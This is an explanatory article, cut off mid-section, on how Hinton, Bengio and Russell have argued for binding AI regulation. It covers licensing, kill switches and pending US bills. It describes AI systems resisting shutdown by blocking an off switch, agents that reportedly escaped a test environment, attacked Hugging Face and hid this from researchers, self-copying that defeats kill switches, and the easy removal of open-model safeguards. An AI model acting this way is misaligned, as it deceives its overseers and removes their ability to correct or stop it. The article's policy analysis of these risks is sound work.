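# How leading machine learning scientists have argued for binding AI rules

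## Who are these scientists, and what is a binding rule?

Since 2023 some of the most prominent researchers in machine learning have asked governments to regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by law. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are the best known of them. The researchers' requests range from a duty to report accidents to a ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Most of the requests are for binding rules, which are legal duties with a penalty for breach. A company that breaches one can face a fine, a lawsuit or an order to stop. A company's own published safety policy is only a promise, and dropping it may bring bad press but not a legal penalty for breaching a binding rule.

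### The scientists

Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, began working on neural networks in 1972. These mathematical models, loosely patterned on the brain, underlie nearly all current AI systems. He was one of the researchers who introduced backpropagation, according to *Geoffrey Hinton*, a profile by the Vector Institute, the Toronto research institute where he is Chief Scientific Advisor. This method calculates how much each connection in a network contributed to an error, so that training can adjust the connections. Google bought his company in 2013. He left Google in May 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported, and began warning publicly about AI that year. Shortly before he collected the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, he said that his new fame would help when he talked about AI risks, according to the University of Toronto Mississauga's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton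 heads to Stockholm*.

Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded. In 2023 he decided to spend the rest of his career reducing catastrophic AI risks, which led him to found the non-profit LawZero in 2025, according to LawZero's *Yoshua Bengio*. LawZero tries to develop AI that is safe by design. Bengio also co-chairs a United Nations scientific panel on AI and chairs the International AI Safety Report, according to the World Economic Forum's *Yoshua Bengio*. The countries at the 2023 AI summit in Bletchley, England, mandated that report. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, according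 to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026). The report surveys evidence and recommends no particular law, so Bengio's appeals for regulation are his own.

Bengio has no startup's share price to protect, but a law that made developers prove their systems safe would raise demand for the kind of methods LawZero works on. He now thinks such methods are promising, and told Fortune in January 2026 that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. According to Fortune (2026), LawZero's backers include the Gates Foundation and the Future of Life Institute. The institute also organised two of the open letters that Bengio has signed.

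Russell took up the subject before the other two. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) is about how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves. He directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, according to the Bennett School's *Stuart Russell*, and he wrote the standard textbook on AI with Peter Norvig. He and Bengio testified alongside Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, at a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee's *Oversight of A.I.* hearing in July 2023.

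Scientists of similar standing disagree with them. The best-known opponents of particular bills, especially California's SB 1047, are LeCun, for years the chief AI scientist at Meta; Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain; and Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, the image collection on which deep learning had its breakthrough in 2012. Their opposition to SB 1047 does not mean that they oppose all regulation.

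### Alignment, loss of control and the frontier

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) summarises an example Hinton gave in a September 2026 interview. Someone asks an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A much smarter one would work out that the person wanted less carbon dioxide so that people could live in a better world, and so probably didn't want them removed. This is only partly reassuring, because a system can understand what someone meant without giving it any weight. Hinton thinks the main concern of current systems is achieving whatever goal they are given, rather than human well-being.

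Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. In the earlier example, the operators might notice the system's plan and try to turn it off. The system can't remove carbon dioxide while it is off, so staying on is a useful subgoal, as it would be for almost any assignment. A sufficiently capable system could pursue that subgoal by blocking the off switch. Misalignment alone is a smaller problem because people can turn off a system that misbehaves and try again, so the scientists mostly fear misalignment combined with loss of control.

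For years the evidence on this came from thought experiments and staged tests. Then, in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had been assigned to exploit a software flaw. According to Hinton, they worked together and tried to hide what they had done from the researchers. OpenAI could still shut the agents down, so this was a failure of containment rather than loss of control as defined above. It still changed the politics, and much of what the scientists asked for in autumn 2026 refers to it.

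Most of the proposed rules would leave ordinary AI products alone and apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models existing at a given time. That category moves. GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023 and is far behind it now. Legislators therefore need a line that a company can check in advance, and several laws have used a compute threshold: an amount of computation used in training above which legal duties apply to a model. The unit is the single arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb is

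$$\text{training operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens comes to about $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. This is just over the $10^{25}$ line at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", and well under the $10^{26}$ line in SB 1047 (which also looked at the cost of training).

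This measure is attractive because a developer can calculate it before training starts, but computation is only a rough proxy for danger. Better algorithms get the same ability out of less computation, and the formula leaves out computation used after training, which can also make a model more capable. Some bills from 2026 use other criteria. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, scales its duties to the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Another bill, which would ban superintelligence, defines it by what a system can do.

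### From voluntary promise to prohibition

The measures in this debate differ in who must act and when. The weakest is the voluntary commitment, in which a developer chooses when to announce that it will test its models or share information, and can change its mind with no penalty except embarrassment. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and allied organisations complained to senators that such commitments go only as far as the companies permit. ARI (2026) asked for enforceable standards set by government.

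A transparency duty is the mildest binding rule. The developer must publish how it assesses and manages risk, usually by the time it releases a model, and must report serious incidents soon after they happen, but it can still release what it likes. In October 2026, more than 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, asked for an international version (BetaKit, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026). Under their proposal, every security incident involving a containment failure would be reported to a new international body and eventually made public.

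Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Someone who is harmed can sue, and a court may order the developer to pay, but liability sets no specific requirements before release. Ordinarily the injured person must show that the developer was careless, whereas under strict liability the developer pays even if it took every reasonable care. Compulsory insurance would move part of this process earlier, because an insurer has to judge the risk before it sells the policy.

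Mandatory testing requires developers to run specified safety tests, or let outside evaluators run them, before release and perhaps during training. A law that requires nothing beyond testing only provides information about the model. Some bills would also let the government block a model that looks dangerous.

Under licensing, a developer or model may operate only with a regulator's permission. Under pre-market approval, a company may release a product only after a regulator has accepted evidence of its safety. Both differ from testing with a power to block in who bears the burden of proof. If the regulator must prove that a model is dangerous, the model can be released when test results are inconclusive, but if the developer must prove that it is safe, it cannot. This matters more for frontier models than for most products, because the tests are still immature and inconclusive results will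 be common. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, from September 2026, Bengio put the burden on developers, asking that they demonstrate to independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as to deploy. He also called for licences and compulsory liability insurance.

Prohibition, the strongest measure, bars anyone from building the system, so the duty applies before training begins. The statement that Hinton and Bengio signed in October 2025 asks for a prohibition on superintelligence, but that prohibition could end under stated conditions. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with a US bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that carries up to 20 years in prison. The bill would make the ban permanent and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, as Cappelletti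 (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

This ordering is rough, because uncapped strict liability could worry a developer more than a testing duty backed by a small fine, and most bills combine several measures. The scientists combine them too. In the September 2026 interview, Hinton compared good regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes, and asked for independent evaluators to test models. Eleven months earlier he had signed the call for a prohibition. The two positions are compatible if the prohibition covers superintelligence and the steering covers everything short of it, though much then depends on where the boundary lies.

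### The two letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, released its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in late March 2023, shortly after OpenAI launched GPT-4. The letter called on all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Labs and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, with independent audits, that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Bengio and Russell signed, but Hinton, who still worked for Google, did not. Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later passed 31,000, but the labs did not pause.

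The letter's main request went to companies, but it did not leave governments out. If the labs failed to pause quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". The signers also wanted developers to work with policymakers on new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, auditing and certification, and liability for harm. So most of the measures above were already there in outline. What legislators did not get was anything they could vote on. The letter named no statute or country and proposed no penalty. It did not define "more powerful than GPT-4" in a way an inspector could measure, and it left open who would decide that the protocols were good enough for training to resume. (The institute published separate policy recommendations that April.)

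The second text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, came out on 30 May 2023 and is a single sentence of 22 words. It calls reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it. So did the heads of the three leading labs at the time, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic, but Meta's leaders did not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

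The sentence contains no measures, binding or voluntary. The omission was deliberate, and the Center for AI Safety later said that the statement's purpose was to establish a consensus about the risks. The statement's brevity probably explains why such a wide range of people signed it, since a lab's chief executive could do so without accepting any duties. It is good evidence that many leading scientists took the risk of extinction seriously in 2023, but it is not evidence that they agreed on licensing, liability or a ban.

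### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

The American entries below involve a recurring dispute over federal preemption, in which a national law overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. A June 2026 draft would have preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford observed in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that three major frontier AI proposals were before Congress by December, and that none would preempt stronger state laws.

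| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter |
| May 2023 | Hinton leaves Google; the Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| 25 July 2023 | Russell and Bengio testify to a US Senate subcommittee |
| 1 August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force |
| 29 September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 |
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
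| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53, a transparency law |
| 22 October 2025 | Hinton, Bengio and others call for a prohibition on superintelligence |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, on frontier model safety |
| June 2026 | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan propose the draft with three-year preemption |
| 23 July 2026 | Obernolte introduces the FRONTIER Act, with audit and incident-reporting duties |
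| 16 September 2026 | Hinton briefs US senators behind closed doors |
| 23 September 2026 | Bengio addresses the UN Security Council; Sanders and Casar present their ban bill |
| 13 October 2026 | More than 400 scientists ask for an international body to track containment failures |
| Early December 2026 | Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act (licensing) and a draft SAFE AI Act join a revised FRONTIER Act; none is law |

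## What have they asked of the US Congress?

Four days before Bengio and Russell testified in July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on security testing and transparency. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the Senate subcommittee, welcomed the commitments but called them unspecific and unenforceable, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the hearing. He wanted to use the session to write enforceable laws. He already favoured licences for high-risk AI development, outside testing, limits on AI in elections and nuclear warfare, and labels on AI-generated content, and he had concluded that the country needed some kind of AI regulatory agency. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, had sponsored a bill with him to let people sue AI companies. Bengio and Russell could therefore spend most of their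 time on how to regulate AI rather than whether to.

### Bengio's four factors

In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) began by grouping the conditions an AI system needs to cause major harm into four factors, and he thought governments could act on each. Because major harm requires all four, a government could lower the risk without solving alignment, for instance by keeping a capable but unreliable system off the internet. Bengio did not sort his proposed measures by factor, and several address more than one, but most clearly belong under one of them.

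| Factor | What it means | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Who can use or modify powerful systems, and under what duties and oversight | Licences for companies and people; only licence holders may have the code and parameters of the most capable models; ethics review boards in labs |
| Misalignment | The system acts against its operators' intentions or society's values | Safety analysis before training, before deployment and afterwards; independent audits; bans on powerful systems that are not convincingly safe |
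| Raw intellectual power | How well the system understands the world and makes plans | Registration of models above a compute threshold; records of the size and scope of training data |
| Scope of actions | What the system can affect, directly or through people | Limits on its use of the internet and other tools; screening of dangerous requests; labels on AI-generated content; social media accounts tied to identified people |

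The licences would cover individuals as well as companies. Bengio compared access to powerful AI with permission to fly a passenger jet, which only a few people get, after checks on their skill and trustworthiness. To prevent a handful of licensed companies from ending up with all the power, he proposed requiring a substantial share of licence holders to spread the benefits, through public funding or goals in the public interest. He didn't say how much computation should trigger registration.

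Bengio wanted governments to ban powerful systems that are not convincingly safe, and he also wrote that no advanced system at the time was demonstrably safe against loss of control. Together, these positions would rule out every system that counts as powerful, so the ban's scope would depend almost entirely on how the law defined "powerful". He also proposed strict requirements or bans on highly advanced AI that is prone to develop its own goals, until there is clear evidence that it is safe. His example was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and penalties. This technique has since become central to training frontier models, so a law with that wording would now cover most of them unless it defined "highly advanced" very narrowly.

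Bengio wanted some of these rules to be criminal laws that restrict or prohibit developing and deploying AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The case for criminal penalties is fairly strong if the stakes are as high as he thinks, because a company with billions in revenue can treat a fine as a business expense, but its executives can't dismiss the risk of prison so easily. But he didn't define the capabilities or propose a prison term. US courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't make clear what it forbids, so the proposal would have needed a lot of drafting before Congress could vote on it.

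He expected the details of any rules to change quickly. He recommended Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as a model, in which the law would set broad objectives and regulators would fill in and update the requirements. (That bill died in January 2025 when Canada's parliament was prorogued.) He also wanted a worldwide treaty and a UN agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, with trade barriers to put pressure on countries that stayed out.

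At the hearing, Bengio told the Senate Judiciary Committee's panel that the right regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI, one that has escaped human control, by perhaps a factor of 100. He said the estimate came from his own calculations, but he didn't show them, and it isn't in his written testimony. It is probably best read as a guess that regulation would help a great deal. His main point was about the risk that would remain, since some people will ignore any rule. He wanted research on countermeasures to that risk, done in several secure labs under multilateral oversight, and total spending on safety at least equal to spending on making AI more capable.

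### Russell's red lines

In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) proposed listing things that no acceptable AI system does, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers, giving guidance on biological weapons or defaming real people. A system that did any of these would have to come off the market immediately, and its provider might also pay a fine. He proposed a list because nobody knows how to write a safety criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence. Nor is there an approved design that developers could follow, as there is for nuclear power plants. Russell was clear that a system could pass this test and still be dangerous.

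One reason for the rule is that it would change what companies spend money on. No government agency can match the investment going into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every area. Russell told the senators that this investment came to roughly $10 billion a month. His written testimony gives $20 billion for the first three months of 2023, which is closer to $7 billion a month, but either figure is many times the budget of the National Science Foundation. If a company had to keep its product off the market after a violation until it could show that the violation would never happen again, it might go out of business. It would then have a strong reason to find out how its systems work, or to redesign them so that it could understand them.

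The incentive is real, but the defamation rule shows how blunt it could be. Russell's examples include ChatGPT inventing a sexual harassment case against a law professor and a bribery conviction for an Australian mayor. Applied as written, his rule would have taken ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot in the world, off the market in the summer of 2023. He seems to have accepted this, since he told the senators that the difficulty of preventing such behaviour was "no excuse". Still, immediate removal is easier to justify for self-replication and break-ins than for libel, because a court can compensate someone for a false accusation but can do much less about software that has copied itself onto thousands of machines.

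To enforce any of this, a regulator would have to know who is building what. Russell wanted licences for providers, and registration of hardware, software and possibly large training runs. He didn't think this had to be onerous. He pointed out that a restaurant needs about ten permits to open, yet roughly 50,000 new ones open in the United States each year. The comparison is a good answer to complaints about paperwork, but regulators know less about what makes an AI system safe than about what makes a kitchen safe.

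He also wanted a new agency with the power to make rules, because Congress could not pass a new law every time the technology changed. The EU, for example, had not foreseen large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and had just had to add a section to its AI Act to cover them. Bengio made the same argument at the hearing, and both men thought a single agency would make it easier for the United States to negotiate with other countries. Congress would now have to spell out the agency's powers more explicitly, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws.

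Russell's termination obligation came from guidelines by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group. Providers would have to build in a demonstrably effective way to shut down a system and any copies it had made, and use it if they detected certain conditions, such as self-replication. Shutting down the copies is the difficult part, because the mechanism would also have to work on computers the provider doesn't own.

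Because none of these rules would stop people who intend to break the law, Russell also proposed a change to computers themselves. Ordinary computers run any program that hasn't been identified as malicious, and he wanted them to run only programs they can verify are safe. At first, the hardware would check for a cryptographic signature from an authorised software producer, much as web browsers already do. Later, each program would come with a mathematical proof of its safety, an approach called proof-carrying code. This is practical for some programs because checking a proof is much quicker than finding one. The scheme could be enforceable because only a few companies make high-end chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars.

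Russell's idea is clever, but it is a long way off for the systems that worry him. A proof needs an exact definition of "safe", which Russell said did not exist, and some understanding of how the program works, which he said was lacking for large language models. Until both problems are solved, the machines would have to rely on signatures, and someone would have to decide who may sign, which would again be a licensing system. Russell himself called the switch a huge lift for governments, industry and users.

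### What the senators asked, and where Amodei differed

Dario Amodei of Anthropic faced the most hostile questions, which were about ownership. Hawley asked how much of the company Google owned, and Amodei said press reports of a $300 million investment and a stake of at least 10 percent sounded broadly correct. Amodei had explained that Anthropic trains its model not to produce misinformation, and Hawley asked whether it also trained the model not to help massive companies make a profit. Amodei said that he couldn't speak for Google and that his company was doing its best to make its systems ethical. Hawley replied that what counts as ethical depends on who controls the technology.

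The scientists' proposals had this problem too. A system could stay within all of Russell's red lines and still concentrate wealth and power in the company that owns it. In his testimony, Bengio came closest to addressing this, with one sentence proposing to bind some licence holders to the public good.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked Russell whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself. He said no, and told the Senate Judiciary Committee's panel that both existing law and its enforcement were insufficient. His example was the federal Do Not Call list, which he thought companies violated hundreds of billions of times a year, or possibly a trillion. That figure can't be right, because it would mean between two and eight illegal calls a day for every American, but few people would dispute that violations are common. Blumenthal shared Russell's concern and added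 that agencies often become captives of the industries they regulate. He suggested letting private citizens sue as a check on this, and the witnesses nodded.

They also nodded when he asked whether AI companies should have to report serious incidents, as airlines do. Amodei said that many areas involve important trade-offs between safety and innovation, but that he didn't think this was one of them. Incident reporting has advanced further than the other measures discussed that day, and California made it law in 2025.

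Blumenthal said a pause in AI development wasn't going to happen because the industry was in a gold rush. Four months earlier, Bengio and Russell had both signed the letter calling for one, but neither challenged him.

There was more disagreement about open-weight models, which the witnesses called "open source". The trained parameters of these models are published so that anyone can run or change them. Meta had recently released two versions of its LLaMA model, and Blumenthal and Hawley had written to the company about the first. Bengio said that he had been a staunch advocate of open source his whole career, but he wanted government to define which systems are dangerous and to make sure that developers evaluate them carefully before release. Amodei thought that the models released so far carried fairly limited risks and that small and medium-sized ones were fine, but he worried about the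 direction in which things were heading. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a user who abuses it or change what the model will do, and it loses both options once it publishes the parameters.

Amodei was closer to the scientists on testing than one might expect from a chief executive. He said that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before any public release, including tests by third parties and government national security experts. His main concern was biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months studying the risk with biosecurity experts and found that AI tools could already supply some of the missing steps in making such weapons, though incompletely and unreliably. He expected AI to be able to supply all of them in two to three years.

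Amodei differed from Bengio and Russell mainly in where he would start. He thought that the science of testing was in its infancy, and that without better measurement any regulatory apparatus would be a "rubber stamp". He therefore wanted Congress to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that develops measurement standards. Russell said there was no doubt that the country would need a new agency, while Amodei was "very agnostic" about whether to create one or extend the powers of existing ones, as long as it happened fast. Amodei's first recommendation, which neither Bengio nor Russell made, was to secure the supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the models stored on company servers, so that America could keep its lead. His tests applied at public release, by which time a developer may have been running the model internally for months.

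Anthropic already did this kind of testing, so a legal requirement would have cost it less than it would have cost some competitors, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong. Amodei's argument about measurement was good, and it raises a difficulty for the scientists' side, because a regulator who has to decide whether a system is "convincingly safe" needs some way to tell.

### December 2023: before training, with a switch for the regulator

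On 6 December 2023 Bengio and Russell submitted statements to a Senate forum on "risk, alignment, and guarding against doomsday scenarios", one of a series organised by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader. The statements were shorter than the July testimony and contained fewer requests, but some of those were tougher.

In July, Bengio had asked for licences, audits and bans without saying exactly who had to prove what, or when. In December, Bengio (2023) proposed in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that developers who intend to build AI that could be catastrophically dangerous must demonstrate that it will be safe before they fully train it, and again before they deploy it. A potentially dangerous system would count as unsafe until proven safe, as a new drug does. He rejected making the government responsible for testing models and finding the problems, and argued that putting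 the burden on companies would give them a reason to invest in safety research. The government would also have the power to stop the development or deployment of advanced models.

The timing is the bigger change. A rule that applies at release lets a company build whatever it likes, and loss of control could in principle happen before anything is released. But a developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the evidence before full training would have to come from smaller models, partly trained versions or theoretical arguments, and large models sometimes have abilities that small ones lack. Bengio asked for "appropriate scientific evidence" that a system would be "sufficiently safe" but defined neither phrase. On a strict reading, probably no developer could have met that standard for a frontier model with the methods of 2023.

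Bengio also wanted a secure, one-way off-switch that the regulator could trigger. "One-way" presumably means that the regulator could shut a system down but not otherwise operate it. He didn't want to rely on developers to unplug a dangerous AI, because an unscrupulous developer might have told it to do the dangerous thing, and an honest one might be making too much money from it to turn it off. A regulator would have neither reason to keep it running. Bengio offered the switch as one of several layers of defence. It would do much less against a system that had already copied itself to other computers, which he described as a real possibility in the same statement.

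To decide which systems need this scrutiny, Bengio would start with the amount of computation used to train them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had just introduced reporting requirements based on this measure. Bengio called the order an important first step but pointed out that it imposed no controls. (Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.) He also thought that a regulator, rather than a company's chief executive, should decide whether a powerful model could be made open-weight. Researchers had removed the safety protections from Meta's Llama 2 with little effort and a few hundred dollars.

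Russell's position had hardened less, because he had already written in July that providers must show that their systems meet safety criteria. In December he made this the centre of his case. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) argues that "safe" is too vague a requirement, and that developers should at least have to prove beforehand that their systems will not cross certain red lines. In July he had proposed that systems be taken off the market if they misbehaved. He also added revealing classified information to the list of red lines, which already included self-replication, break-ins and defamation.

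For open-weight models, Russell proposed that every copy should register itself and contain code that lets a regulator terminate it. This is hard to reconcile with his remark in the same statement that removing the guardrails from these models is trivially easy. Anyone who can do that can probably remove the termination code too. In July he had called policing the spread of software essentially impossible. The proposal makes more sense combined with his hardware scheme, in which computers would not run altered copies, but the December statement mentions that scheme only in passing.

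The forums led to a policy roadmap in May 2024 but not to a federal law on frontier models. By then the main legislative fight was in California.

### Hinton and the Senate in 2026

Hinton did not testify in July 2023, and his best-known appearances before American legislators came three years later. On 29 July 2026 he spoke to state legislators in Chicago. States were a sensible audience because Congress had done so little. In *The Myth of Inevitability*, Rubenstein (2026) argues that unless Congress acts, states have a political opening and a moral duty to protect their citizens' safety.

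After the containment failures of that summer, senators wanted to hear from Hinton as well. Curi (2026) first reported, in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, that Bernie Sanders had arranged a bipartisan briefing on what he called the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. The other announced speakers were Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face incident, according to Stan (2026) in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. The briefing took place behind closed doors on 16 September and left no public transcript like the one from 2023, so Hinton's remarks there are harder to establish than what he said outside. Fourlis (2026) reported in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, for the Greek edition of HuffPost, that Hinton warned on his way out that there was perhaps one year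 left to set limits.

Such deadlines call for a little caution. In July 2023 Amodei told senators that restraints had to be in place by 2025 or 2026, and possibly by 2024, or "we're going to have a really bad time". Those years have almost passed without a federal law, and senators who remember his warning may discount Hinton's new one. This history doesn't show that Hinton is wrong about the next deadline, particularly as AI systems are far more capable than they were in 2023.

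The same week, a Republican senator tried to fast-track a bill that would let the government shut down any AI system that looked dangerous. A single objection from a fellow Republican blocked it, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). Hinton told CNN that a kill switch won't work in the long run.

Hinton's doubt about a kill switch only partly conflicts with the views of Bengio and Russell, who both asked for one in 2023. A switch works as long as people know where a system is running and can still use the switch. Bengio's December 2023 statement describes how an advanced system might get around this by copying itself across the world. A kill switch could therefore be well worth having for the systems of 2026 and still fail against much more capable ones. A senator could share Hinton's doubt and still vote for the switch, as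 long as it isn't the only safeguard.

Binding rules had poor political prospects in any case. Congress had no consensus on AI, and President Trump remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). On the day of the briefing, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the November midterm elections, though a few senators were still trying. A few days earlier, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, had reported that senators from both parties were preparing an AI safety bill. A week after the briefing, Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence that would also create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.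 The department would be a more ambitious version of the agency Russell had asked for.

In an article in The Economist on 13 October, Bengio and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig took up two further subjects, antitrust law and whistleblowers. Both fill gaps in the 2023 requests. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so companies that agreed to slow down together could be sued. A duty to report incidents works only if the company admits that an incident occurred, and its employees may know about it before anyone else. In June 2024, Bengio, Hinton and Russell had endorsed an open letter in which AI company employees asked for protection from retaliation for raising concerns.

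### The bills pending in December 2026

As Hashim and colleagues described them, the three frontier AI proposals before Congress in early December would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. That is more than Congress seriously considered in 2023. The proposals differ in how much they require of developers before the government steps in.

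Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act requires the least, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The regulator could block a model, but there would be no fixed list of things a model must not do. Such a list was the core of Russell's proposal.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to what the two scientists requested in December 2023. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Bengio had asked for the first check earlier, before full training, and he repeated that request at the UN Security Council in September 2026.

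The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which could address the danger some models pose before release. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Neither Bengio nor Russell asked for limits on capability growth in 2023.

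This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses, so the sponsors of all three will almost certainly have to start again in the next Congress. Most of the SAFE AI draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if the next Congress passed the draft in its first month, those measures would not apply until the middle of 2028, most of a year after the deadline Hinton gave in September.

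## Should AI need approval, as drugs, aircraft and reactors do?

Schiff's bill and Bengio's December 2023 statement both call for a form of pre-market approval, which other industries have used for decades. Bengio wanted governments to treat potentially dangerous AI "like a new drug whose safety needs to be demonstrated". Russell told senators that governments had regulated "nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals, and sandwiches" reasonably well, and that in each case the provider must show that its product meets stated safety criteria before selling it. He would keep that requirement even if providers couldn't meet it.

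The sandwich comparison was partly a joke about how few rules AI faces, and it doesn't quite fit. A café needs permits, has to follow hygiene rules and gets inspected, but nobody approves a new sandwich before it goes on sale. Drugs, airliners and reactors do need approval, and their regulators have standards to judge applications against. Russell conceded that AI has no such standards yet, and that nobody could even identify the earlier systems whose further development might threaten human existence. He compared the existing ways of making chatbots behave, such as training them on human ratings, to reactors that "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently". How much AI regulation can borrow from the older industries therefore depends on how their regulators decide that something is safe enough.

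### Drugs

A drug company first tests a promising molecule in the laboratory and on animals. It then applies to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test it on people, and may start if the agency doesn't object within 30 days. Phase I trials give the drug to between 20 and 100 people, usually healthy volunteers, to look for toxic effects and find a tolerable dose. Phase II trials use up to several hundred patients. Phase III trials typically use 300 to 3,000, and usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The company submits all the results, and the FDA aims to decide about ten months after accepting the application, or six for a priority drug. Amodei writes in his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the whole path typically takes seven to eight years. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market.

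The FDA has no general numerical limit on risk. It asks whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use, so it tolerates much worse side effects in a cancer drug than in a headache pill. Even a large trial can miss a rare side effect. If $n$ patients take the drug and none of them suffers a particular harm, then with 95% confidence

$$\text{true rate of harm} < \frac{3}{n}$$

approximately. A clean trial of 3,000 patients is therefore compatible with one case in every 1,000. This is why the FDA keeps watching a drug after approval, and why it can order further studies or withdraw the drug. Companies are less diligent at this stage. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

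Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist and historian of the FDA. He and Ezell define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a veto, where the regulator uses the test results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Because the regulator usually sets a higher bar than the company would set for itself, the company tests more. It also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust, since most of its future profit depends on products that still need approval. This incentive should be at least as strong in AI, where companies release new models every few months and customers quickly move to the newest. The FDA also controls experiments. Drug companies need permission before they give an untested molecule to a volunteer, which is a precedent for Bengio's request for approval before full training.

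Drug trials are harder to copy for AI. A blood pressure drug has a defined use and a measurable endpoint, whereas people use the same AI model to write poems and to run computer networks. Toxicologists know that many drugs damage the liver, and they have standard ways to measure the damage. An approved molecule stays the same, while further training or new software tools can change what a model does. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that a failed drug usually sits harmlessly on a shelf, but someone could steal a model that its developer never released.

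### Aircraft

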